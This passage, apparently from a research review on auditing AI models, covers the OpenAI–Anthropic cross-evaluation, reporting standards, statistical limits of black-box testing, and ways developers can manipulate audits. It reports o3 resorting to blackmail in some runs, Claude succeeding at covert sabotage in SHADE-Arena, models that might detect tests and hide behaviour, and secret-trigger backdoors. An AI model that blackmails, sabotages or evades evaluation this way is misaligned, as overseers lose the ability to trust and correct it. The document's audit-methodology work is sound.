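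Even within OpenAI's factual tests, which model does best depends on how success is measured. On questions about real people, the Claude models made very few false statements, but o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, o3 and the Claude models had about the same ratio of correct to incorrect answers. The Claude models therefore don't seem to know much less than o3, and the difference is mostly that they guess less often.

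The companies also ran Claude in different configurations. OpenAI turned reasoning on by default, while Anthropic left it off when its AI auditor tested Claude. This setting can matter a good deal, since the Claude models did better without reasoning on one of OpenAI's jailbreak tests. Combining the two reports into one profile of Claude Opus 4 would therefore mix results from two configurations.

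Anthropic's text-only harness, built for Claude, put the OpenAI models at a disadvantage because they had to write their tool calls into the conversation instead of using OpenAI's own mechanism. GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool errors in about 6% of all transcripts. Anthropic believes this had little effect on its findings about misuse and sycophancy but complicates the results of tests that rely heavily on tools. In a separate test, SHADE-Arena, a model has to complete a harmless task while secretly carrying out a harmful one. The Claude models succeeded at the sabotage much more often, but Anthropic attributes most of the difference to its own software, which did not preserve a model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next.

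Tests also tend to reflect the models their designers had in mind. OpenAI's testers had found many of the multi-turn prompts by attacking OpenAI's models, then ran them on Claude. Anthropic had built its blackmail scenarios around Claude's known weaknesses and had to modify them for o3 and o4-mini. In the modified version, o3 resorted to blackmail in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%, but Anthropic does not consider these figures directly comparable with those for other models. A test built around the weaknesses of one company's models may miss those of another's, so a good result on a borrowed test is weaker evidence than a bad one.

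Automatic grading also caused problems. For one jailbreak test, OpenAI took 60 forbidden questions and disguised each in about 20 ways. The Claude models scored slightly lower than o3 and o4-mini, but after reading a large selection of the failures, OpenAI's staff concluded that most of the gap came from grader errors. In one case, a landlord who despised certain groups of people asked what to tell prospective tenants instead of saying so. The grader passed Sonnet 4, which declined outright, but failed Opus 4, which listed lawful screening criteria that apply equally to all applicants. The grader made such mistakes with every model, but more often with Claude, because it had trouble recognising a polite redirection as a refusal.

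In another test, the grader applied its rule correctly, but the rule was too simple. The system message told the model to speak only in poems, and the user then described a friend having a severe allergic reaction. Every model dropped the poetry and gave plain medical advice, which OpenAI considers the right behaviour, but the grader marked them all as failing.

Both companies cautioned against reading too much into their results. OpenAI ruled out exact comparisons because it knew its own models better and had more access to them. It also warned that its tests were deliberately difficult and did not represent how often models misbehave in ordinary use. Anthropic called the absolute values of its AI auditor's scores meaningless because they depend on a fairly arbitrary choice of starting instructions. It thought clear differences between models were usually real, however. It gave no numbers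 for deception or self-preservation because its auditor and judge had both performed poorly in those scenarios. Anthropic tested the models through the API, so its findings may not carry over to ChatGPT, which can have additional instructions and filters.

Because of these limits, the exercise was better at finding problems than at ranking models. Anthropic recommends reading its blackmail results as proof that such behaviour can occur, which a single clear transcript can establish even if the harness is poor. The companies also exchanged results before publication to reduce the risk of serious misunderstandings. Anthropic expects such close coordination to remain a small part of its testing because it takes so much work, and thinks publishing test materials would scale more easily.

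### Reporting formats

A standard reporting format could save both sides some of this work by getting them to record the same details every time. To measure how far current practice is from that, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected about 102,000 published results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed for a basic rerun, such as the temperature or the maximum number of tokens. For the 180 pairs of model and benchmark with results from both the developer and an outsider, the outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of these settings on average, and the developers' entries contained none.

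The figure for developers may be too harsh. Reuel and colleagues gathered their data from leaderboards, evaluation software and community contributions, so their system may have missed settings that a developer disclosed only in a footnote to an announcement. Such gaps are less likely to explain how rarely anyone checks a result. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5%. Some of these differences will be noise, because the 5% threshold is the same for every benchmark and ignores ordinary variation between runs.

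Reuel and colleagues propose Evaluation Cards in response. Software assembles each card from existing databases and identifies every score at five levels: the family of benchmarks, any composite index, the benchmark, the part of it and the metric. For example, the claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH refers to the accuracy that Artificial Analysis reported on the advanced part of MATH-500, a version of MATH. The card also flags missing settings and thin documentation, and shows who reported the score and whether other reports differ. Readers can choose a technical or plain-language view. But the card can only display published information, and its reproducibility check does not cover random seeds or hardware.

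*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) focuses more on the circumstances of an evaluation. It recommends that auditors report who they are, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed the work. It also recommends that they justify their methods and state their limitations and assumptions, including the threat model and what counts as good performance. Those two assumptions were the points in dispute over gpt-oss.

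Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 0 to 2 on each of these items, and the average was 0.86. Reports did best on limitations (1.30) and on what the evaluators had tested (1.25), and worst on access and resources (0.35) and the integrity of the process (0.15). No report explained what would make its findings out of date. Outside evaluators did not always disclose more than developers. Among the reports on o1, the American and British institutes' joint report averaged about 1.2, OpenAI's own document 0.89, and METR's 0.78. These scores measure disclosure, not the quality of the testing, and a three-point scale is coarse. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that small auditors may not have time to fill in a card, and that readers may be unable to verify its contents.

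McCaslin and colleagues' *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) sets out 28 criteria, in six categories, for reporting tests of dangerous abilities in chemistry and biology, and gives examples of good reporting. Developers can use it as a checklist, and outsiders can use it to judge whether a report contains enough information to assess the quality of a test. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applies the standard to three developers' reports from the spring of 2025, all published before it existed. The main limitation of this first version of STREAM is that it covers only chemistry and biology. Reuel and colleagues object more generally that forms filled in by hand repeat work developers already do for their model documentation, and that few organisations have adopted such forms in the past.

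Governments have concentrated on how to run a test. NIST's January 2026 draft, AI 800-2, has three parts: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. It recommends that evaluators share details and data, and lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, approves of the structure but objects that the draft concentrates on accuracy and treats repeated trials mainly as a way to reduce uncertainty. It argues that repeated trials also show how reliable an agent is. Two agents may both score 80%, but one may always fail the same fifth of the tasks while the other fails unpredictably on any of them. A company can avoid giving the first agent the tasks it fails, but it can't do the same with the second.

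The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together institutes from nine countries and the European Union, built on NIST's draft in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Under its instructions, outside evaluators should record the model version, the company hosting it, the exact version of the test code, the prompts, and the settings for running and scoring the test. They should also keep full logs and list the settings they tried and rejected. Evaluators who adjust their prompts to get better results should do so on one set of questions and report the score on another. The suggested starting point is to keep back 20% to 30% of the questions for the reported score.

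NAAIMES also has a useful rule that scoring should always be the same for the models in a comparison, but prompts and settings may differ if the aim is to get the best performance from each model. By this standard, the graders in the OpenAI–Anthropic exercise were a more serious problem than the differing configurations.

NAAIMES also suggests comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating any large discrepancy. This is a good way to find a broken setup, but it could be risky, because an evaluator who looks for bugs only when the scores disagree will tend to end up agreeing with the developer, whether or not the developer is right.

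The NAAIMES document does not cover the interpretation of results or tests of agents, safeguards and behavioural tendencies, though many of its practices also apply to agents. Developers and auditors have had some of their hardest disagreements in these areas. UK AISI says in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) that the network will next give particular attention to agents.

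None of these formats requires a developer to make everything public. In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's AI safety institute distinguishes three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as government institutes, and developers. Evaluators might withhold a jailbreak from the public but share it with the other two. The same arrangement could have worked for OpenAI's thresholds. METR wanted developers to show such thresholds at least to outside reviewers.

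### "The model scores 80%"

Suppose a developer announces that its new model "scores 80%" on a suite of cybersecurity tasks and implies that the model is not yet dangerous. An auditor can't test this claim, because almost any result would be consistent with it under some choice of settings. The table gives a testable version. All the details are invented.

| Field | Restated claim |
|---|---|
| Model | The version released on 1 October, reached through the public API |
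| Suite | Version 2.1, all 500 tasks |
| Harness | A public harness, version 3.4, with a command line and a file editor but no internet access |
| Settings | Highest reasoning effort, default temperature, up to 5 million tokens per attempt |
| Trials | Five attempts at every task; the score is the average pass rate |
| Scoring | A hidden program checks each solution; confirmed cheats and refusals count as failures; runs that crash for technical reasons are repeated |
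| Refusals | 0.4% of attempts |
| Result | 80.0%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between single runs |
| Baseline | Professional security testers with eight hours per task solved 85% |
| Threat model | A criminal with ordinary programming skills, API access and $100 to spend per task |
| Threshold | Stronger safeguards at 90%, fixed before the test |
| Decision | No setup available to this attacker would reach 90% |
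| Evaluator | The developer's own staff ran and scored the test |

Several of these fields let the auditor put a limit on how much the counting rules could have affected the score. Because refusals account for 0.4% of attempts, counting them all as successes would raise the score by at most 0.4 points. If the developer had left out 20 tasks or withheld the number of refusals, the auditor would have had to allow for a wider range of possible scores.

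The result needs two margins of error because an auditor could test it in two ways. If the auditor repeats the test with the same tasks and settings, only the variation between runs matters. An average of five runs has a standard deviation of 1.5/√5, or 0.67 points. The auditor's average has the same standard deviation, so the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of √(0.67² + 0.67²), or 0.95 points. About 95% of the time, the auditor's score should fall within 1.9 points of the developer's, between roughly 78% and 82%.

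If the auditor writes 500 new tasks of the same kind, the choice of tasks also affects the score. In ISED's example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%. For 400 successes in 500 tasks, the same method gives an interval of about 76% to 83% for the success rate on tasks of this kind in general. The auditor's score on one new set could fall slightly outside this range by chance, since the new tasks are a sample too. The statistical models NIST has studied can often estimate this uncertainty more precisely.

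Suppose the auditor repeats the test exactly and gets 75%. Chance is an unlikely explanation, so the two sides should compare their logs task by task. If the extra failures are mostly runs that stopped early, the auditor's machines or connection may be the cause. If the transcripts are similar but the scores differ, the two sides should check the scorer.

A score of 75% in the auditor's own harness would not contradict the developer's 80%, which applies only to the harness named in the table. It would also not be evidence that the model can reach 90%.

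The decision depends on the best result an attacker could achieve, so it needs a separate test with whatever harness and budget the threat model allows. If one setup costing $60 per task reached 92%, above the threshold even after allowing for error, the developer's 80% would still be a correct measurement, but its claim that no such attacker could reach 90% would be false. The auditor would have to take the developer's word for some other fields, including when the developer set the threshold, unless the developer had shown the threshold to someone outside the company before the test.

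## What an auditor can establish from outputs alone

An auditor with black-box access, who sees only a model's outputs, can check some of a developer's claims but not others. A small change in a claim's wording can determine whether the auditor can check it.

| Claim | What outputs can show | What limits the result |
|---|---|---|
| The model sometimes does X | One genuine transcript proves it | It doesn't show how often X happens |
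| The model can do tasks of type Y | Successes put a lower bound on ability | A better harness or a larger budget might raise the bound |
| The model scores 80% on a named suite | A rerun can support or contradict the score | The auditor needs the developer's settings |
| The model does X in 2% of a defined set of cases | A random sample gives an estimate and a margin of error | The estimate covers only that set of cases |
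| The model never does X | No number of tests can prove it | A clean test only limits how often X happens on similar inputs |

An auditor doesn't need a good test to prove that a behaviour occurs, as Anthropic's rough blackmail scenarios for o3 showed. Success on a hard task is similarly strong evidence of ability once the auditor has ruled out cheating and lucky guesses.

Safety claims tend to be close to the last row. When a developer reports that a test found no harmful outputs, readers may conclude that the model doesn't produce them.

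### Zero failures in n trials

Suppose a model fails on a proportion p of requests of a certain kind, and an auditor tests n of these requests, chosen independently and at random. The chance of passing one test is 1 − p, so the chance of passing all n is (1 − p)^n. An auditor who sees no failures will want to know how high p could still be. The usual convention is to rule out any p that would give such a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest remaining value satisfies

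(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is close to 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%, so the model might still fail 1,000 times in a million similar requests. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about 3 million trials without a failure. Auditors need fewer trials if they accept a higher failure rate and less confidence. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests control systems trained by trial and error, calculates that about 45 runs without a failure are enough to show, with 90% confidence, that a system fails less than 5% of the time.

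*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the bound to AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests. If a model passes every request, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57%, or about one in 174. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1% would still have a 59% chance of passing them all.

Kaur doesn't dismiss public benchmarks, which are large enough to test for common harms but much too small for rare catastrophic ones. A clean result on 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely if the failure rate is 0.5% as it is if the rate is 1%, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. But the same result is only 1.3 times as likely at a rate of 0.05% as at 0.1%.

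The formula is also valid only if the trials are independent, but benchmark writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that passes one of them will probably pass the rest. A standard correction divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, 3,000 prompts are equivalent to about 880 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.1% to about 0.34%. Kaur treats this correction as an approximation.

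Anthropic's documentation for Claude 2 shows why reports should also state what counts as a trial. The company sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had produced at least one harmful answer. Readers can estimate from this that between 0.3% and 3.1% of similar prompts would do the same. But users receive individual answers, and nobody outside the company can calculate the rate per answer because Anthropic didn't report how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful.

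The number of answers sampled per prompt can greatly change the result. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open-weight models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most probable token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with ordinary random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. Qwen2.5-7B also started at 1.6% but reached only 64%, so a test with one answer per request would have missed the difference between the two models.

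A second model judged these answers. At this scale, a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would make about 63% of requests appear to have produced harm. The judge's real error rate was probably well below one in 10,000, since it flagged only 18% of requests for another model, Olmo-3-7B.

Estimating such small probabilities takes far fewer samples with white-box access. Angell and colleagues altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered version, and weighted each answer by how much more or less likely the original model was to give it than the altered one. This let them estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. An auditor who sees only outputs can't do this, because the method requires the model's weights and the probability of each answer.

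Extrapolation can also reduce the number of tests needed. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability p that each test prompt would produce a harmful output, even if it hadn't done so yet. For the riskiest prompt in a set of n, they expected −log(−log p) to rise roughly linearly with log n. They fitted this line to the ten riskiest prompts in a small test and extended it. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

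A factor of ten is a wide margin for a safety decision, but an auditor could not have made any forecast from a clean score on the same 900 prompts. Most of the experiments calculated p from token probabilities, which many black-box auditors don't get. These auditors could estimate p by asking each question many times, but that would cost much more.

### Inputs unlike those in the test

All these methods depend on the test inputs resembling the inputs the model will receive in use. Three thousand clean trials in English provide little evidence about a failure that occurs only in Welsh. More trials in English wouldn't help, because the 3/n bound applies only to the kind of input the auditor sampled.

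Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and a similar benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 requests from real chatbot users. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real requests. They may still be good tests of deliberate misuse, since attackers' prompts may resemble them much more than ordinary requests do. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check this.

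Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how badly such a mismatch can mislead an auditor. Suppose some feature of the input triggers failures, as snow might for a self-driving car. The trigger appears in a proportion ε of test inputs and a proportion δ of real ones, and it raises the failure rate by L. After m random tests, any method of estimating the failure rate in use will, in the worst case, have an average error of at least

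(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m

If a trigger appears in one test input in 100,000 but in half of real inputs, and the model fails only when it is present, the average error after 10,000 tests is still at least 11 percentage points. This is a worst-case result and isn't evidence that real models have such triggers. It also assumes that the auditor samples at random. Srivastava's corresponding bound is far smaller for an auditor who chooses each query based on earlier answers.

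The obvious remedy is to test on real requests. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) shows how a tester could use such requests to decide when to stop testing, by bounding the chance that the next one will reveal a new kind of failure. The idea comes from a 1953 method for estimating the chance that the next animal a naturalist sees will belong to a new species. If 1,000 tests reveal five kinds of failure that each appeared exactly once, the classic estimate of the chance that the next test will reveal a new kind is 5 in 1,000.

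Testers who recalculate an ordinary bound after every test, and stop when it looks good, will sometimes stop because of a lucky run of results. Li and colleagues designed a bound that remains valid however often testers check it. On records of real coding sessions, it was also tighter than a standard bound that doesn't allow for repeated checking. But the test inputs must come from real use, or the tester must know how to reweight them to match real use. Usually the developer has the data needed for this, but the auditor doesn't.

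An auditor without usage data can define an artificial set of inputs. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026), a separate model defines a reproducible distribution of prompts, and a search concentrates on the prompts that produce the most extreme responses while tracking how probable those prompts are. With as few as 200 queries, the method estimated how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce responses that use excessive computing resources. The estimates allow a fair comparison between models, but they don't measure how often customers would see such responses.

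Auditors can also search for failures directly, as red teams do when they attack a model and adapt to its answers. Kaur counts a whole campaign of this kind as a single trial, because each prompt depends on the ones before it. A single trial can still be informative. Suppose a team's method breaks 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of acceptable ones. Failing to break a model is then nine times as likely if the model is acceptable as if it is unsafe. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts with no failures to give equally strong evidence that a failure rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%.

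Those success rates are invented, and a team can learn its real rates only by attacking models it already knows to be unsafe or acceptable. According to Kaur, developers routinely build models with known dangerous abilities but almost never report how often their tests detect those abilities. Without that figure, a reader can't tell whether an attack failed because the model is safe or because the team is weak. The figure would be too high if the model under test recognised that it was being tested and hid the behaviour.

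### Epoch AI's check of GPQA scores

Black-box access is well suited to reproducing a score, which is a less ambitious task than showing that a model is safe. Epoch AI compared published scores on the science benchmark GPQA-Diamond with its own results for the best model it had tested from each of eight developers.

| Model | Published score (%) | Epoch's score (%) | Gap (points) | Epoch's standard error (points) |
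|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

For each model, Epoch divided the gap by its standard error. A ratio above 1.96 in either direction would have been statistically significant, but none exceeded 1. Epoch concluded that developers rarely overstate their scores systematically.

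However, the test could have missed a moderate overstatement. With standard errors of 2 to 3.2 points, it would flag a published score only if that score was about 4 to 6 points above Epoch's, which is 8 to 12 more correct answers on the benchmark's 198 questions.

The reported GPQA scores average 0.66 points higher than Epoch's. Mistral had not published a score for its model, so Epoch used a third party's figure that the company had endorsed. Without that figure, the average gap rises to 1.14 points, and six of the seven self-reported scores are higher than Epoch's. If each score were equally likely to be higher or lower than Epoch's, six or more would be higher about 6% of the time. This is weak evidence that developers' scores run slightly higher than Epoch's. Developers may choose settings that suit their models, or Epoch's setup may produce slightly low scores for every model. Epoch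 acknowledges that its analysis wouldn't detect bias in its own scores.

Combining the standard errors in the usual way would give the wrong margin of error for the average gap, because that calculation assumes the errors are independent, and Epoch and the developers all used the same questions. If GPQA-Diamond covers topics that GPT-5 knows unusually well, both OpenAI's score and Epoch's will overstate how well GPT-5 would do on similar questions, and these errors largely cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. A set of unusually easy questions would also raise the scores of all eight models.

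Epoch's standard errors seem to come mostly from this shared error. For Claude Opus 4.1, the textbook formula for 198 randomly chosen questions gives √(0.732 × 0.268/198), or 3.1 points, almost the same as Epoch's 3.2. A real gap of 2 or 3 points between two runs of the same questions could therefore be mistaken for noise.

A more sensitive test would compare the two sets of results question by question, but developers would have to publish their results for each question as well as the total. An auditor could then use methods like those in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which estimate the difficulty of individual questions and separate the sources of variation in a score.

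Even an exact match between the auditor's score and the developer's would confirm only the reported score, because both would be too high if the model had seen the questions in training. GPQA-Diamond is easier to reproduce than most benchmarks because it needs no tools, so Epoch's result may not carry over to tests of agents.

### The dispute over whether outputs are enough

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is too limited for a rigorous audit. An auditor can't try every possible input, so they have to guess which ones matter and can miss unusual failures. They also can't study a model separately from the filters around it. A developer who knows the tests can correct the answers to those questions without fixing the underlying fault. Explanations based only on outputs are often misleading, and outputs are little help in fixing a problem.

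In *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on the blog mathbabe, Cathy O'Neil, whose company audits algorithms, rejected all five points. Her audits use all the historical data she can get on how a system treated real people, so she doesn't have to guess which inputs matter. She thinks an audit should determine whether a system is causing harm, and the people who fix the system should find the cause. An auditor who finds that an algorithm treats Black patients badly has, in her view, found what matters. An auditor who was also paid for repairs would have a reason to find problems, or to find only those that can be fixed. O'Neil doesn't care how a system reasons as long as it consistently passes a good range of tests.

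This argument is convincing for a system that makes decisions about a known group of people, such as one that screens loan applications. The records contain the cases that matter, and an auditor can measure differences between groups without knowing how the system works. But an auditor can't get these records by querying a model. O'Neil gets them from companies, sometimes because a regulator insists. Getting records this way is close to what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest.

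O'Neil's argument is much weaker for a powerful model that nobody has used yet. There are no historical records, and attackers will look for inputs that ordinary users would never try. A single failure could also be catastrophic, and passing a few thousand tests can't rule out a failure rate of one in a million. The cause of a good result can matter too. If a separate filter blocks dangerous requests that the model itself would answer, the protection disappears once someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them. An auditor who sees only the refusal may be unable to tell whether it came from the filter or the model.

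White-box access doesn't prove safety either. Casper and colleagues suggest that understanding a model's internal workings could provide evidence that a failure is absent, which no finite set of queries can do without further assumptions. For example, an auditor might want to know whether a model tailors its answers to users' politics. If no classifier could tell from the model's internal activity whether a user was liberal or conservative, that would be stronger evidence against tailoring than a set of even-handed answers. But an auditor can try only some classifiers, and Casper and colleagues describe thorough analysis of large models as an unsolved problem. For now, white-box access is most clearly useful for finding failures, through stronger attacks and fine-tuning.

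*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for any audit and examines when auditors need more. It supports this minimum by arguing that querying works for any kind of model and provides evidence about the particular system under audit. It also describes the results as guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice, but that holds only if the company gives auditors the same system as everyone else.

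### When a company can answer auditors differently

*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) recounts a case that Reuters reported in 2025. Japanese regulators searched for scams in Meta's public library of the advertisements on its platforms. Meta monitored the keywords they used, repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the scam advertisements it found. As a result, the regulators' searches made scams look less common on Meta's platforms than a wider check would have.

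A company can also mislead people through its explanations. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares such a company to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but may blame their shoes. A company can automate this by making a decision with a model that uses age, for example, then building a second model that ignores age but reaches the same decision for that customer, and explaining the second model instead. Many such models exist for any single decision, so no one can detect the lie from one explanation.

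An auditor who sees only outputs can show that an explanation is false by comparing two decisions. If a bouncer says he turned one person away for wearing white shoes and then admits someone else in white shoes, his explanation was false. In general, the auditor looks for two people who are the same in every legitimate respect but receive different decisions. One such pair proves that the company uses a forbidden feature, but the auditor can't prove that it doesn't without checking every possible pair.

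Le Merrer and Trédan tested how hard it would be to find a contradiction, using a neural network trained on German credit records. Replacing a customer's age, sex and marital status, employment and foreigner status with another customer's changed the decision 4.25% of the time. At that rate, an auditor needs about 106 pairs for a 99% chance of finding a contradiction. Changing only sex and marital status altered 0.27% of decisions, so the auditor would need about 1,700 pairs. A company could make such a search impractical by limiting how many queries each user can send.

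*Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) considers a company that answers the auditor honestly and then changes its model, keeping only the answers the auditor has seen. Suppose a lender has 200 applicants from one group. An auditor checks a random 100 and finds that the model approves 50, so the estimated approval rate is 50%. The company could then change its decisions on the other 100, moving the true rate anywhere from 25% to 75% without contradicting any audited answer. Random sampling gives an accurate estimate for the model the auditor tested, but it doesn't limit how the company changes its other decisions afterwards.

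Yan and Zhang call an audit manipulation-proof if its estimate would stay within a chosen error ε for every model the company could be using that fits the answers so far. The auditor therefore has to know what kinds of model are possible. If a lender, for example, uses a simple weighted sum of d variables, its decisions on some applicants limit its possible decisions on others, so the auditor can query the most informative applicants. Under favourable conditions, the number of queries then grows in proportion to d × log(1/ε), whereas random sampling needs a number proportional to 1/ε² just for an accurate estimate. The best deterministic procedure takes too much computation to run, so Yan and Zhang also designed a practical randomized one that needs nearly as few queries.

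*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) points out that auditors usually have to work within a limited query budget agreed with the company beforehand. For a large language model, that budget can probably provide only a very weak guarantee, because the model is so flexible that its answers to one set of prompts do little to restrict its possible answers to others.

An auditor can try to catch the company manipulating its answers. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) argues that this requires some prior knowledge of what a likely set of answers looks like. It also notes that manipulation is easier when the company receives all the questions before answering any of them. Sending questions one at a time makes manipulation harder and lets the auditor base each question on earlier answers.

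Godinot and colleagues calculate how few answers a company might need to change. With 400 test cases split evenly between two groups, it can hide a one-point difference in approval rates by changing two answers. Suppose the auditor has included k questions to which it already knows the system's true answers, and each has a probability q of going unnoticed by the company. If the company changes m of its n answers, the chance of catching it is

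1 − (1 − qm/n)^k

With five such questions and q = 0.8, an auditor would catch the two changes only 2% of the time.

Hiding which cases count can help an auditor detect whether a company has changed its answers to pass. The company first answers a much larger set of cases and commits to its answers. The auditor then uses a cryptographic method to retrieve some of them without revealing which ones. To be confident of passing, the company has to change answers throughout the larger set, which makes the changes easier to detect. In calculations for three datasets, this often roughly doubled the chance of detection. The improvement may be smaller in practice because the calculations use a number of changes that would be enough to pass, and fewer might also be enough.

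The method would be harder to use for AI agents. One attempt at a long task can cost $10 or more, so a company would object to running thousands of tasks that nobody scores. The method also wouldn't stop a company from using a better-behaved model for the whole set. The auditor could detect this only by comparing some answers with those that ordinary customers receive.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest company selling access to a language model could recognise specially constructed audit prompts and send them to a different model from the one that serves customers. It therefore recommends prompts that look like ordinary use, and its own method sends each prompt only once. Standard benchmark questions do not hide an audit well because they are public and easy to recognise.

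Even disguised tests can miss unsafe behavior. Srivastava shows that a company could in theory build a model that behaves unsafely only when it receives a secret signal. Under common cryptographic assumptions, an auditor who didn't know the signal would have almost no chance of telling this model from a safe one, however well they chose their questions.

An auditor may test a different system from the one customers use, even when the developer is honest, because developers often supply early checkpoints or relax their filters for the test. Developers of the most capable models mostly volunteer for outside testing, and deliberately deceiving an auditor about which system it is testing would be a serious risk for them. Once the model is on sale, the auditor can repeat some of the tests through an ordinary customer account. If the results differ by more than chance would explain, the earlier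 findings may not apply to the product. Matching results give some reassurance, but only about the kinds of prompt the auditor repeated.

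## Checking which model was tested and whether it had seen the test

Anyone who relies on a test score assumes that the model tested is the one named in the report and that the questions were new to it. If either assumption is false, even a correctly calculated score may mislead.

### One name, several models

A developer may test an early checkpoint and release a later one, or tune a variant for one purpose and advertise its score under the name of the whole family. A company that hosts a model may serve a compressed copy, which stores each weight with fewer bits to reduce memory use and computing costs. It may also send some customers' requests to a cheaper model.

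Benchmarks are poor at detecting compression. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, compared Llama 3 70B with a copy compressed to 8-bit precision. The original scored 78.2% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and the copy scored 77.8%. On GPQA-Diamond, the copy scored higher, at 33.2% against the original's 29.6%.

The best-known case of a tuned variant is Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta released in April 2025. Meta's launch announcement, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, cited a score of 1417 on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. That score belonged to an "experimental chat version", which ranked second on the site according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Meta gave the public a different version, which ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5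 Sonnet, AiNews reported.

LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons behind the ranking. The Decoder (2025) found that the experimental version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model to please voters. Mark Zuckerberg said, in remarks Willison quoted in May 2025, that it had been "relatively easy" to tune a version that could reach the top, and that the released model had no such tuning.

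Meta had labelled the variant experimental, so readers could have noticed the difference without any technical test. The released model was also reasonably good for its time, ranking 15th of 101 models at its release on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks. It has since fallen to 160th of 248, according to Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick*.

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored 25.2% on FrontierMath, Epoch's benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, when other models scored about 2%. In April 2025, Epoch tested the version that OpenAI had just released and got about 10%. According to a TechCrunch report republished by BusinessGhana, the December version probably used more computing power. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, had said at the time that the result came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", and OpenAI had also published a lower-bound score.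 OpenAI described the released model as "tuned for speed", according to Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*.

Both scores may therefore be correct, but only the lower one is for the model customers could buy. Newer OpenAI models had already overtaken o3 when TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* reported the gap between the two scores. Neither o3 score is directly comparable with current scores, because Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems in June 2026.

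In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) suggest giving every version of a model an arbitrary identifier. Auditors and customers could then check that they are discussing the same version without the developer having to reveal how the model works. But the developer assigns the identifiers, so an auditor who doubts the developer's word needs other evidence.

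### Comparing samples of text

To identify a model, auditors need to compare many of its answers statistically with those of a known copy, because two copies of the same model can answer the same prompt differently. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to commercial services hosting Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, with the models set to choose the most probable token every time. The outputs never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies, probably because of differences in hardware and software.

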